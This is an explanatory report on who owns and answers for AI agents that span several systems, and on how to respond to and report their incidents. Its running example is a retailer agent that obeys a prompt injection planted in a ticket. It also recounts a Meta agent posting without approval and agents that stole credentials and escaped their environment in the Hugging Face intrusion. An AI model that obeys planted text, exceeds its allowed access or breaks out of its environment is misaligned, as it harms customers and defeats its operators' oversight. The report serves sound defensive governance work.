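NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), which US federal agencies must follow, describes the usual ownership model. An organisation draws an "authorization boundary" around each system, enclosing its people, processes and technology. The same management generally controls everything inside the boundary. The system owner and the information owner decide on access together. A senior manager, called the authorizing official, then decides whether the risk of operating the system is acceptable.

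The boundary also limits what that official is accountable for. Any system that exchanges data with this one has its own boundary and its own accountable official.

Data that passes between systems with different owners needs a separate agreement, even when the owners are two teams in the same company. *Managing the Security of Information Exchanges* (Dempsey, Pillitteri and Regenscheid, 2021) recommends that senior managers from both sides sign agreements setting out what data each side may access and how it may use and must protect that data. These agreements matter because each side usually has "little or no control" over how the other runs its system. How formal an agreement needs to be depends on the harm a leak would do. For low-impact data sent by file transfer, an entry in a tracking system may be enough.

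In cloud services, the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what it puts there. According to theCUBE Research, early customers often assumed that the provider was protecting their data too, and Amazon had to teach them otherwise.

An agent such as the refund agent counts as a user in this model, because NIST's definition of a system user includes a process acting on behalf of an individual. Users have duties, such as following policy, using systems only for defined purposes and reporting suspicious behaviour. An employer can dismiss an employee who ignores these duties but can't discipline a language model. The duties therefore fall to whoever runs the agent, and the retailer may never have decided who that is.

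### Approving each access but not the sequence

Three of the retailer's owners each approved access to one system, but an agent with access to all three can carry what it reads in any of them into any other. If it can read and write in $k$ systems, the owners make $k$ access decisions, while the number of one-way routes between systems is

$$k(k-1)$$

An agent with access to three systems creates 6 possible one-way routes between them, and an agent with access to ten creates 90. Read-only access removes some of these routes, but the system owners still never considered the routes themselves.

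Two sequences did the damage at the retailer:

- An attacker wrote a ticket, the agent read it and marked orders as returned, and the payout program refunded them.
- The same ticket led the agent to copy customer records into a folder, and a scheduled job sent the new file to the marketing vendor.

Every step had permission. Nobody had approved either sequence, because each one crosses boundaries that different people answer for.

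In its guidance, NIST partly addresses this by asking organisations to assess the "totality of risk" from their systems and connections, and by giving that job to senior risk and security officials instead of the system owners. Dempsey and colleagues also tell planners to consider what other connections a partner's system has. But somebody has to notice that there is something new to assess, and adding an agent may not look like a new system or connection.

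An article republished by Silk, which sells cloud storage for databases, describes how accountability becomes unclear. A database team sees query volumes and costs rise and traces them to agents that another team has launched. The agents use existing service accounts and got their keys through the normal developer process. Nobody filed an infrastructure change request because the company classed the agents as applications. The database team had data showing that something had changed, but no formal way to object beforehand. The article names no company, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

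### What each party can say in its defence

The following table covers a case in which customer support set up the refund agent, finance runs the payout program, and an outside provider supplies the model.

| Party | What it controlled | What it can truthfully say | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | The agent's task and who could start it | "Every owner granted the access we asked for." | That a changed order could pay out money, or that one folder fed a marketing vendor |
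| Ticketing vendor | The ticketing service | "The token was valid." | That an agent was using Dana's token |
| Database team | The `orders-svc` account and its rights | "The account had permission to run every statement." | The ticket that prompted the statements |
| Cloud platform team | File storage and its logging | "The agent saved the file in a folder it had permission to use." | Why the agent saved it |
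| Finance | The payout program and the payment contract | "The program refunds orders marked as returned, and it did." | That an agent had marked them |
| Payment company | The payment service | "The requests came from the retailer's own program." | The orders behind the requests |
| Marketing vendor | Its copy of the file | "The retailer sent us the file by the agreed route." | That nobody at the retailer meant to send it |
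| Model provider | The model | "We warn customers that planted text can steer it." | Which systems the retailer had connected |

These defences are all true, but some are weaker than others. The database team let the agent share an account with the reporting job, and the cloud platform team had left read logging off. Customer support launched an agent without asking what would happen to the data it changed. Somebody can own and fix each of these faults.

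No one was responsible for deciding whether a program that reads messages from strangers should also be able to change records that trigger payments. Customer support knew strangers could write tickets. The database team knew the agent could change orders. Finance knew the payout program relied on the order status, and had probably built that program long before anybody planned an agent. The decision required all of these facts, and no one person had them.

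The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in 1980. He argued that when many officials contribute to a government's decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 paper *Accountability in a Computerized Society* applied the idea to software and listed it as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The other three are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. At the retailer, somebody could easily blame the computer by saying that the agent did it. That would describe events accurately, but an agent can't explain itself to customers or repay them.

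### The Meta incident of March 2026

At Meta, one company owned both the agent and the systems involved, and people still disagreed about who was at fault.

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the answer was wrong and was meant only for the engineer. An employee acted on it, and for almost two hours afterwards, Meta employees could view company and user data they weren't authorized to see. Meta rated the incident "SEV1", its second-highest severity level. The Information, which saw an internal incident report, broke the story.

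Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that, according to Meta, there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. That lack of evidence is reassuring only if Meta logged who read the data during those two hours.

Clayton told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee dealing with it knew it was a bot. Clayton said the incident would not have happened "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks". This places the fault with the person who followed the advice.

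Others place responsibility elsewhere. The AI Incident Database lists Meta as the alleged developer and deployer of the system that caused the harm. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) attributes the exposure to a "rogue AI agent", in a summary that is AI-generated and isn't the OECD's official view. AGAT Software, which sells monitoring for agents, argues that blaming an engineer for trusting a tool the company had deployed leaves the structural problem in place. But AGAT wrongly says Meta blamed the engineer who used the agent, when Clayton's remark was about the engineer who acted on the agent's advice.

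Clayton is right that a check by that engineer would have prevented the exposure. It would also have been prevented if whoever configured the agent had required approval before it posted, or if the access system had required a second person to confirm the change. When several people could each have prevented the harm, showing that one of them could have isn't enough to make that person accountable for it.

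The Verge notes that a person could have posted the same bad advice as the agent, though a person might have tested it first. The engineer who acted on the advice bears some responsibility, as they would have if a colleague had given it. Meta is accountable as a company because it supplied the agent and ran the systems that allowed the change, but it is much less clear who inside Meta should answer for a failure to which the agent, the engineer and the systems all contributed.

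### What surveys show about ownership

Several surveys suggest that other organisations would struggle with these questions too. In the most relevant, Arkose Labs' *2026 Agentic AI Security Report* (2026), only 26% of organisations were very confident they could prove an agent's part in an incident. Arkose Labs carried out the survey in February, according to Stojan's *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (2026). The table compares it with surveys by Deloitte, Economist Enterprise (2026) and Okta (*AI Agents at Work 2026*, 2026).

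| Survey | Who answered | When | Sponsor | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkose Labs | 300 security, fraud, identity and AI leaders worldwide | February 2026 | Arkose Labs, which sells agent controls | 26% very confident they could prove an agent's part in an incident |
| Deloitte | 662 senior technology leaders at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | December 2025 to February 2026 | Deloitte, which sells consulting | 11% see legal, compliance and risk staff as critical to their objectives |
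| Economist Enterprise | More than 800 respondents worldwide | Published June 2026 | Rubrik, which sells data recovery | 98% report a disruptive incident involving an agent |
| Okta | 292 executives and vice presidents, plus knowledge workers | 2026 | Okta, which sells identity software | 90% of executives confident they can see which AI tools staff use |

Arkose Labs describes the 26% figure in one place as confidence in proving an agent's "involvement" in an incident and in another as being able to prove that an agent "caused" one. The retailer can prove involvement as soon as it finds `refund-agent` in a log, but to prove that the agent caused the refunds, it must trace the altered orders through the payout program. If respondents had only involvement in mind, even fewer might be confident about proving cause.

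Sampling error is a smaller worry. If the 300 leaders were a random sample, the 95% margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.26 \times 0.74}{300}} \approx 0.05$$

or about five percentage points either way. But executives who agree to answer a survey about agent risk may differ from those who don't, and this calculation can't correct for that.

The confident 26% might not be the organisations that could actually produce proof. Okta concludes from its survey that executives are overconfident, because employees' answers show widespread use of unapproved AI tools. A company can test its own ability by having an agent change a harmless test record and asking the response team to prove, from the owners' logs alone, which agent made the change and who had authorised it.

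The 98% figure depends heavily on what counts as a disruptive incident, which might include both a failed task that somebody had to repeat and a deleted database. Rubrik, Okta and Arkose Labs all sell products for the problems their surveys describe. That gives them a reason to choose broad questions and striking headlines, though it doesn't make the figures false.

The surveys support the claim that many organisations feel unprepared, but they can't show which form of ownership works best, because they don't compare how incidents went at companies with and without a named owner for each agent. Any answer to that question has to rest on argument and on cases.

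### Are these only old access failures?

One answer is that companies don't need a new form of ownership. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, sees agents as amplifying existing risks through the access they inherit.

Much of the refund example fits this view. Shared accounts, excessive permissions and keys left in files all existed before agents, and so did the attacker's trick. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file and overwrote it at the request of a user who lacked that permission. He called the compiler a "confused deputy", and an agent that obeys a planted ticket is another.

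Even good access control would leave part of the problem unsolved. Suppose the agent could change only the order that a ticket concerns. Customer support needs it to have that access because handling refunds includes marking orders as returned. An attacker could still plant instructions in a ticket about their own order and collect a refund they weren't owed. In the Meta incident, the agent apparently needed no improper access to the data, because an employee made the change.

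Someone defending Cosgrove's view could reply that narrower permissions would still have greatly reduced the damage, since one ticket could have changed only one order instead of 10 and the agent couldn't have copied 1,200 customer records. That is a good reason to fix access first. But somebody still has to decide whether the combination of permissions that remains is acceptable, and access reviews that each cover one system don't make anyone responsible for that decision.

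### Dividing responsibility by control

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has extended the cloud model to agents. Its framework, described in CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026), divides an AI system into five layers and assigns one responsible party to each component:

- business and usage, which covers regulation and decisions about how to use the AI
- information, which covers data and what agents may access
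- application, which covers the product built around the model
- platform, which covers the services that host and run the model
- model provider, which covers the model and its known weaknesses

CoSAI gives the example of a chatbot that exposes personal data after a prompt injection. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting its weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for protecting the infrastructure, the application developer for the guardrails and access controls, and the organisation using the chatbot for the rules about which data it may reach. Investigators can then ask which controls failed and who must fix them, instead of arguing about whose fault it was.

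This would help the retailer assign repairs. The database team, for instance, would fix the shared account, while customer support and its developers would add a check on what the agent does with tickets. But the payout program is ordinary software outside the AI layers, and it acts on a database value without checking it. A framework that assigns an owner to every component of the AI system could still omit the connection that let a changed order trigger a payout.

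CoSAI would probably hold the organisation using an agent accountable for its business rules, including those for when a person must step in, as it does in its example of an agent that negotiates contracts. Under the framework, responsibility also shifts from users towards developers and agent platforms as an agent becomes more autonomous. However, naming the organisation does not tell the database team which person to call. Thompson had a similar concern that when a group is collectively responsible, each member may have nothing in particular to answer for.

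### Sharing accountability along the supply chain

Vellante and Case start with the decision rather than the technology and follow that decision through five stages: intent, authority, action, consequence and recovery. Before an agent goes into use, every handoff between parties should have a named owner, a record that nobody can alter and an agreed way to recover. Vendors answer for the integrity of their platforms, while customers answer for the agent's goals, how much authority they give it and when it is safe to resume business.

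This approach reveals the retailer's problem more directly than a list of layers does, because anyone naming an owner for the handoff from orders to payouts would have to notice that the handoff exists. The same is true of the folder that feeds the marketing vendor.

Agreeing on handoffs in advance works less well for connections nobody planned. The July 2026 agents reached Hugging Face through a Modal customer's application and used an account at another storage company. OpenAI couldn't have arranged handoffs with those parties because it didn't expect its agents to reach them.

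Authority is also harder to judge than it looks. theCUBE Research first presents the Hugging Face incident as a case where agents acted without authorization, then uses it as the example of an action that was "authorized but inappropriate". The first description is correct, since the agents stole credentials and broke out of their environment. SiliconANGLE's *Why every AI agent needs an org chart* (2026) makes a similar mistake when it says the model stayed within the boundaries of its assignment. If specialists can't agree on whether the agents had authority in the best-documented case available, companies in a dispute are unlikely to agree either.

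Planned connections are still worth naming because they caused all the known harm at the retailer. The approach needs another measure for parties that have no contract with the agent's operator. It also leaves the retailer with a list of owners for separate handoffs, and someone still has to read the whole list and decide whether to launch the agent.

### One accountable owner

Deloitte recommends that each important use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and a risk owner, with one of them clearly accountable for the outcome. It warns against making the head of security accountable by default, since security staff don't decide what the business wants from an agent.

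Sy, who works for the software vendor AvePoint, makes a stricter version of the proposal in the SiliconANGLE article. The owner must be a named individual, not a team or a shared inbox. Other named people must review the agent's work, approve its riskier actions and be able to shut it down. Sy argues that an agent missing any of these is merely "configured", not governed.

At the retailer, the obvious person to hold accountable is the head of customer support, whose department wanted the agent and benefits from it. But this person can't read the database team's logs, change the payout program or tell the payment company what to do, so they could be blamed for decisions that other people made. Thompson criticised the same weakness in hierarchies, where the person at the top may ritually take responsibility for something they neither controlled nor knew about. Meta's statement shows that blame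 can also fall on somebody much lower down who happened to take the last step.

The proposal answers this objection only if the owner gets power along with the title. The head of customer support would need the right to refuse to launch the agent, to stop it, and to require each system owner to explain what happens to data the agent writes. An honest explanation from finance would have revealed the route from orders to refunds. The owner would have to explain the outcome and make sure each fault gets fixed, but wouldn't have to take all the blame. The database team would still be responsible for the shared account.

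Under NIST's model, the retailer could already draw a boundary around the agent itself, including its instructions, credentials and connections, and have an authorizing official accept the risk of operating it. That official would have to consider these parts in combination, because together they make up the agent. The official would also need to renew the approval whenever somebody gives the agent another tool. OpenAI's changes after July only partly address this, because they list the decisions that need an owner but don't name the roles.

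This is the most convincing of the arrangements for use inside a company. The accountable owner still needs CoSAI's layers and Vellante and Case's handoffs to know whom to ask. Another drawback is that a company with hundreds of agents may give one manager dozens of them, too many to examine properly. A retailer could reserve the full procedure for agents that handle money or personal data, or that read text from outsiders.

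### Making the developer pay

Naming an owner inside the retailer does not help outsiders harmed by the agent. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The draft had one Republican backer in early December.

Developer liability avoids part of the problem of many hands, because a victim wouldn't have to work out which of a dozen people made the decisive mistake before asking for compensation. In 1996, Nissenbaum argued for similar treatment of consumer software under strict liability, which makes a producer pay for a defect even if nobody can show that the producer was careless. She also wanted to separate compensation from answering for what happened, so that a company couldn't pay and leave the cause unexplained.

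The rule fits the Hugging Face incident well because OpenAI both developed the models and ran them. It fits the retailer's case less well because the model provider didn't connect the agent to the orders database or design payouts that relied on the order status. If the provider had to pay for the resulting losses, the retailer would have less reason to be careful, and the provider might restrict what all its customers could do. "Unintended" is also hard to define when an attacker intended the action, the retailer didn't, and the model followed the instructions it read.

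Lawmakers could reduce these problems by letting a developer that compensates a victim recover part of the cost from a careless operator. The victim would get paid sooner, and the companies, which hold the transcripts and logs, would argue about fault between themselves. This seems fairer than leaving the victim to reconstruct the incident, but it would only work if courts could distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in how someone used it.

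There is some precedent for making the operator pay when the people harmed are its own customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. As CoSAI recounts, the airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. If the 1,200 customers complain about the marketing file, the retailer probably can't use that argument about its agent either. It could try to recover the cost from the model provider under their contract, but they may have signed it before anybody thought of giving the agent access to orders.

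## Running the response and notifying those affected

The head of customer support may be the right person to answer for the refund agent, but would be a poor choice to run the response to its breach, because the investigation has to examine that person's own decision to launch the agent. The retailer needs a separate incident lead with authority from senior management to coordinate every system owner until the response ends.

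### An incident lead and two names per system

The example role table in CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) makes an incident commander accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, while engineers do the technical work. Legal staff are accountable for what the company tells outsiders. This split is sensible because the person deciding whether to cut off payments shouldn't also approve a press statement. But all four roles in the table are within one company, so none of them covers the ticketing vendor or the payment company.

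Google gives each crisis response a "single-threaded owner", who has no other job until the crisis is over. It also makes someone responsible for one live document that records the agreed facts. Without such a document, each of the retailer's system owners would soon have its own count of affected customers.

Each system needs a contact who can change it, for instance by blocking an account, and a log custodian who can preserve, search and export its records. In a small team one person can do both jobs, but two people are better because the contact will be busy with containment while log entries expire, and because the person who configured a system shouldn't be the only one to search it for faults.

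The lead can instruct the retailer's teams but can only make requests of outside companies. CoSAI therefore recommends contracts that define incident roles across cloud services, model providers and the tools that coordinate agents. For the ticketing vendor, the most useful terms would be a phone number someone answers at night, a deadline for suspending log deletion, and a right to receive search results for named accounts and request IDs.

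A company whose agent has broken into somebody else's system may first hear of it from the victim. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends creating a channel for reports from affected third parties. The people who read those reports need to know that the company runs agents and whom to call.

### Who may stop the agent without asking

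The refund agent followed the attacker's instructions for 40 minutes. In 2025, criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached, according to one firm's figures in the FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*. The guide is about attackers with automated tools, but its advice also applies to companies' own agents. An organisation should settle beforehand which protections act automatically, who can act without waiting, and which decisions stay with the person in charge of the service.

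A plan template from the City of San José goes further and authorises the AI response team in advance to take whatever steps it deems necessary to contain an incident. This is simple, but some steps disrupt much more than the agent. The retailer could agree on something narrower:

| Action | Who may take it alone | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the refund agent | Anyone on call in customer support or security | Employees handle refunds by hand |
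| Revoke Dana's token and the `refund-agent` identity | Security on call | Dana has to sign in again |
| Disable `orders-svc` | Database team on call | The hourly report stops |
| Cancel the payment key | Finance on call, or the incident lead if finance doesn't answer within ten minutes | The retailer can't issue refunds until it has a new key |

Restarting an agent should be harder than stopping it. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends involving executives more personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. This works for a restart, but it would be too slow for a stop unless somebody on call can pause the agent first and tell the executives afterwards.

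Shutting down too much is also a risk. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that responders who don't understand an incident's scope could suspend whole systems unnecessarily. A team that doesn't know which accounts the agent uses may have to switch off every system the agent might have reached.

The FBI suggests testing two protections on one service and then repeating an everyday task to see whether the service still works. The retailer could disable the agent's accounts on a quiet morning and have an employee issue a refund by hand.

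### The inventory to write before launch

Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for AWS customers, advises companies to prepare for an AI system's failure by listing its non-human identities, mapping its data flows end to end, documenting how it fails and drawing up one decision tree for containment. For an agent that crosses systems, much of this fits into a table with one row for each system it uses. The retailer's row for the orders database, turned on its side, might look like this:

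| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | Order tool, which looks up orders and changes their status |
| System owner | Database team |
| Credential | `orders-svc`, shared with the hourly reporting job; reads all 50,000 customer records |
| Log location | Statement log on the database team's log server, with the order tool's call identifiers |
| Retention | 30 days |
| Reversibility | The nightly backup can restore an order, but not money paid out because of it |
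| On-call contact | Database engineer on call, by phone; a named member of the security team is log custodian |

Filling in the row would have exposed the shared account before launch. The reversibility entry is the hardest to fill in accurately, because the database team has to find out what other programs, including finance's payout program, do with an order's status. The file storage row would have included "reads not logged", and somebody could have decided whether that was acceptable for an agent that reads messages from strangers.

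The agent's accountable owner should approve a new inventory row before the agent gets a new tool. The inventory must not contain the credentials themselves, and it should be kept where the agent can't read it, since an attacker could use it to find the systems the agent can reach.

An inventory lists only planned access, so it would omit the payment service, which nobody meant the agent to reach. The retailer can reduce this gap by running a secret scanner over every system in the inventory and removing the keys it finds. For a stranger's system, the best preparation is a procedure for quickly finding the right security contact.

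Responders must also be able to read the agent's own records. According to the law firm Reed Smith, US interagency guidance suggests combining separate agents' logs into one human-readable log for the whole system, including reasoning and tool use. With such a log, the incident lead could see, without opening two transcripts, that `lookup-agent` was working for the refund agent.

### Stopping the agent without losing its memory

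Shutting down the machine an agent is running on destroys evidence that may exist nowhere else, such as the text assembled for the model's next step, the commands still in progress and any secrets that a program has decrypted.

CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment. If the retailer followed this literally, the agent could keep reading customers' records during the copying. It read 1,200 customers' records in 40 minutes, an average of 30 a minute, so a ten-minute copy could expose another 300 people.

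Many cloud platforms offer a way around the choice, because an operator can pause a virtual machine, which stops every program on it but keeps the contents of its memory. The retailer could then proceed as follows:

1. Pause the machine. If that isn't possible within a minute or so, stop the agent outright and accept the loss.
2. Revoke its credentials. The pause doesn't affect anyone who has copied them, or programs the agent started on other machines.
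3. Copy the memory and the disk, and hash the copies.
4. Shut the machine down after somebody has confirmed that the copies open.

Revoking the credentials before stopping the agent is risky because an agent whose credential stops working may look for another one, which is how the PocketOS deletion began.

If the retailer has to stop the agent outright, it loses less evidence than it would with most malicious software, because most of what the agent learned during the task is in the transcript. This holds only if the agent's software saves the transcript as it goes, preferably on another machine. But programs that the agent wrote and started are ordinary processes, and their memory may be the only record of what they did.

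Privacy settings can make the paused machine's memory more valuable because, as Microsoft notes, privacy-by-design defaults limit the records available to investigators. If the retailer has chosen not to store prompts, that memory may hold the only copy of the text the agent received.

Some responders may want to let the agent continue to learn what the attacker is after. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, lists "surveillance vs. interdiction" among the topics a response policy should settle in advance. For the refund agent, letting it continue is hard to justify because it had real customers' data and could trigger real payments. Responders can experiment later with an isolated copy and invented records, although the copy may not behave as the original did.

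Brennen also recommends a short-term containment plan for every AI system before it goes into use, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. The retailer's plan could be one line saying that employees handle refunds by hand until the accountable owner approves a restart.

### How much the published guidance helps

Brennen's slides summarise a 2024 guidebook from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The next table compares the slides with CoSAI's framework and two recent US government publications, one of which is NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

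| Guidance | On scoping | On several owners |
|---|---|---|
| CoSAI's framework | Estimate the scope during triage; use trace and session identifiers to follow an incident across services | Divides duties between AI providers and their customers, and asks for contracts that define incident roles |
| Brennen's slides | Not among nine topics for a response policy | Ask who makes decisions and who is accountable, without mentioning other companies |
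| NIST's bulletin | Lists monitoring and evidence collection as future work | Lists coordination among developers, deployers and users as future work |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Create a channel for third parties' reports and coordinate with affected parties |

CoSAI's framework is the most useful of these for a breach like the retailer's. It dates from October 2025 and gives, as its example of a "rogue" agent, one that closes a curtain because the user said thanks. Its advice on trace identifiers also assumes that every service keeps them, which an outside vendor may not do. Still, Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, was recommending it a year later, and observed that not many organisations had updated their response plans for AI incidents. (Hengesbaugh is a lawyer who advises companies on data and cybersecurity.)

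The NIST bulletin announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST plans to update SP 800-61 and clarify the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. The payment company and the marketing vendor didn't develop, deploy or use the agent, but the response can't succeed without them.

The joint publication by NIST, NSA and CISA sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It covers "SI control incidents" ("SI" again means AI), in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and breaks the operator's stated or implied limits by doing so. The PocketOS deletion and the Hugging Face intrusion would both qualify.

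The retailer's breach would not, as far as the evidence goes. NIST, NSA and CISA treat actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, even though the instructions came from an attacker. Since responders may not know at first whether anyone attacked the agent, a company should use the same procedure for the first hours of either kind of incident and classify it later.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The playbook is most likely this joint publication, which appeared seven weeks earlier. Saying that it ignores victims would go too far, since one of its ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, but it is written for the organisation running the agent. Hugging Face, which had to scope an intrusion by agents whose operator it didn't know, would find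 little there for a company in its position. The practices are also voluntary, so a victim can't insist on them.

### Who must notify whom

CoSAI lists a long series of notification laws, including a separate one in each of the 50 US states, and advises companies to consult a lawyer. Suppose that the retailer sells in the European Union and is a US public company. The main rules to check are then these:

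| Rule | Who tells whom | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33(1) | Controller tells the data protection authority | Becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours where feasible |
| GDPR, Article 33(2) | Processor tells the controller | Becoming aware of the breach | Without undue delay |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Controller tells the people affected | A breach likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |
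| NIS2, Article 23 | Covered organisation tells the national authority or response team | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report within a month of that notice |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Public company tells investors | Deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material | Four business days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system tells the market surveillance authority | Establishing a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and a serious incident | Immediately, and within 15 days of becoming aware; sooner for deaths and some other cases |

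Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The retailer is the controller of its customers' data. The ticketing vendor is a processor, and so is the marketing vendor if it only sends mailings for the retailer. A breach includes accidental loss or alteration of data as well as unauthorised access, so an agent can cause one without an attacker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for notifying the authority from 72 to 96 hours and requiring that notice only for high-risk breaches, so companies should check which version is in force.

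NIS2 applies to organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud computing. It covers online marketplaces, but usually not an ordinary shop that sells its own goods. The ticketing vendor may be covered as a cloud provider and have to file its own report.

Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, the four days start instead when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. Two refunds and 1,200 customer records are unlikely to be material to a large retailer, so the four days would probably never start.

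The AI Act's duty wouldn't apply to the refund agent, since the Act doesn't class handling refunds as high-risk. For systems that are high-risk, an amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, as The National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

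CoSAI's list also includes CIRCIA, a 2022 US law on reporting incidents in critical infrastructure. Its detailed rules were still pending in late September, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026).

These laws mostly assign duties to the organisation that holds the data or runs the affected system. That suits the retailer's case, where the agent's operator was also the victim, but it works badly when one company's agent breaks into another's systems. Article 33 requires the victim to report its own breach but places no clear duty on the agent's operator to tell the victim, and the victim may not know there was a breach. Services Australia did not hear about the OpenAI agent on its portal for 84 days. Coordinating with affected parties would address this if companies did it, but a legal deadline would be more reliable.

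### When the retailer's clocks start

The agent stopped at 10:40 on a Monday. Suppose that at 14:00 the database team tells the incident lead that the agent read customer records on an attacker's instructions. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022* treat a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The retailer therefore has 72 hours from 14:00, until the same time on Thursday, to notify the authority, even though nobody has finished counting the affected records.

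If the database team had known at 11:00 and not told anyone until 14:00, it would be safer to assume that the clock started at 11:00. A regulator is unlikely to accept that a company didn't know what its own database team knew, so every team needs to know how to reach the incident lead.

| Who | Must tell | When |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Data protection authority | By Thursday 14:00 |
| Retailer | Affected customers | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
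| Ticketing vendor | Retailer | Without undue delay, if it finds that somebody improperly read or changed the retailer's tickets |
| Marketing vendor | Retailer | Without undue delay, if it finds that the file spread further |
| Retailer | Payment company | Immediately, to cancel the key and the pending refunds |
| Retailer | Investors | Within four business days of deciding that the breach is material, if it ever does |

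If the ticketing vendor discovers a breach first, the guidelines treat the retailer as aware once the vendor informs it. The retailer's 72 hours start then, so a slow vendor doesn't shorten them, but customers still wait longer to be told. The vendor must inform the retailer "without undue delay", which is vague, so the retailer's contract should set a number of hours.

Whether the risk to customers is high depends on what the records contain and who received them. A file that went only to a contracted marketing vendor is less dangerous than one the attacker obtained. The agent also replied to tickets, so someone has to check those replies for customer data before the retailer decides it doesn't need to write to anyone.

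### Reporting a range while the inquiry continues

By Thursday the retailer has established that the agent read the order records of 1,200 customers, and it can't yet explain two queries that returned 400 others. The GDPR allows for this. Article 33 asks for the approximate number of people "where possible" and lets the controller supply information in phases. The first report could read:

> Between 10:00 and 10:40 UTC on Monday, an AI agent acting on an attacker's instructions read the order records of at least 1,200 customers and changed 10 orders. A file of those 1,200 records then went to our marketing vendor. The order records of 400 other customers were also read through the account the agent used. We do not yet know whether the agent read them, so the total number of customers whose order records it read is between 1,200 and 1,600. The agent could also open 3,000 stored files. Its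 own record lists 12 of them, and we have no log that rules out the others. We are still checking the ticketing system and will send an update next Monday.

Reporting a range of 1,200 to 1,600 customers would be better than reporting "about 1,400". The inquiry may end at either 1,200 or 1,600, but no current explanation of the two queries supports 1,400. The range also needs to be labeled as counting only customers in the orders database. The stored files and tickets may name other people, and a headline of "up to 1,600 affected" would leave them out.

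If the risk is high enough to require notices to customers, the two groups need different letters. The retailer can tell the 1,200 customers that the agent read their records and that a copy went to a vendor. It can tell the other 400 only that somebody may have read theirs without permission. It might reasonably hold the second letter for a day if an employee is checking whether they ran the two queries, but the incident lead should set a deadline, after which the retailer treats the 400 as affected unless somebody has explained the queries.

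When the number changes, the retailer should send the authority a dated correction that gives the old figure, the new one and the evidence that changed it. If the agent turns out to have run both queries, the 400 customers need a second letter saying so. If an employee ran them for ordinary work, the retailer should tell any of the 400 who received a warning that it was a false alarm.
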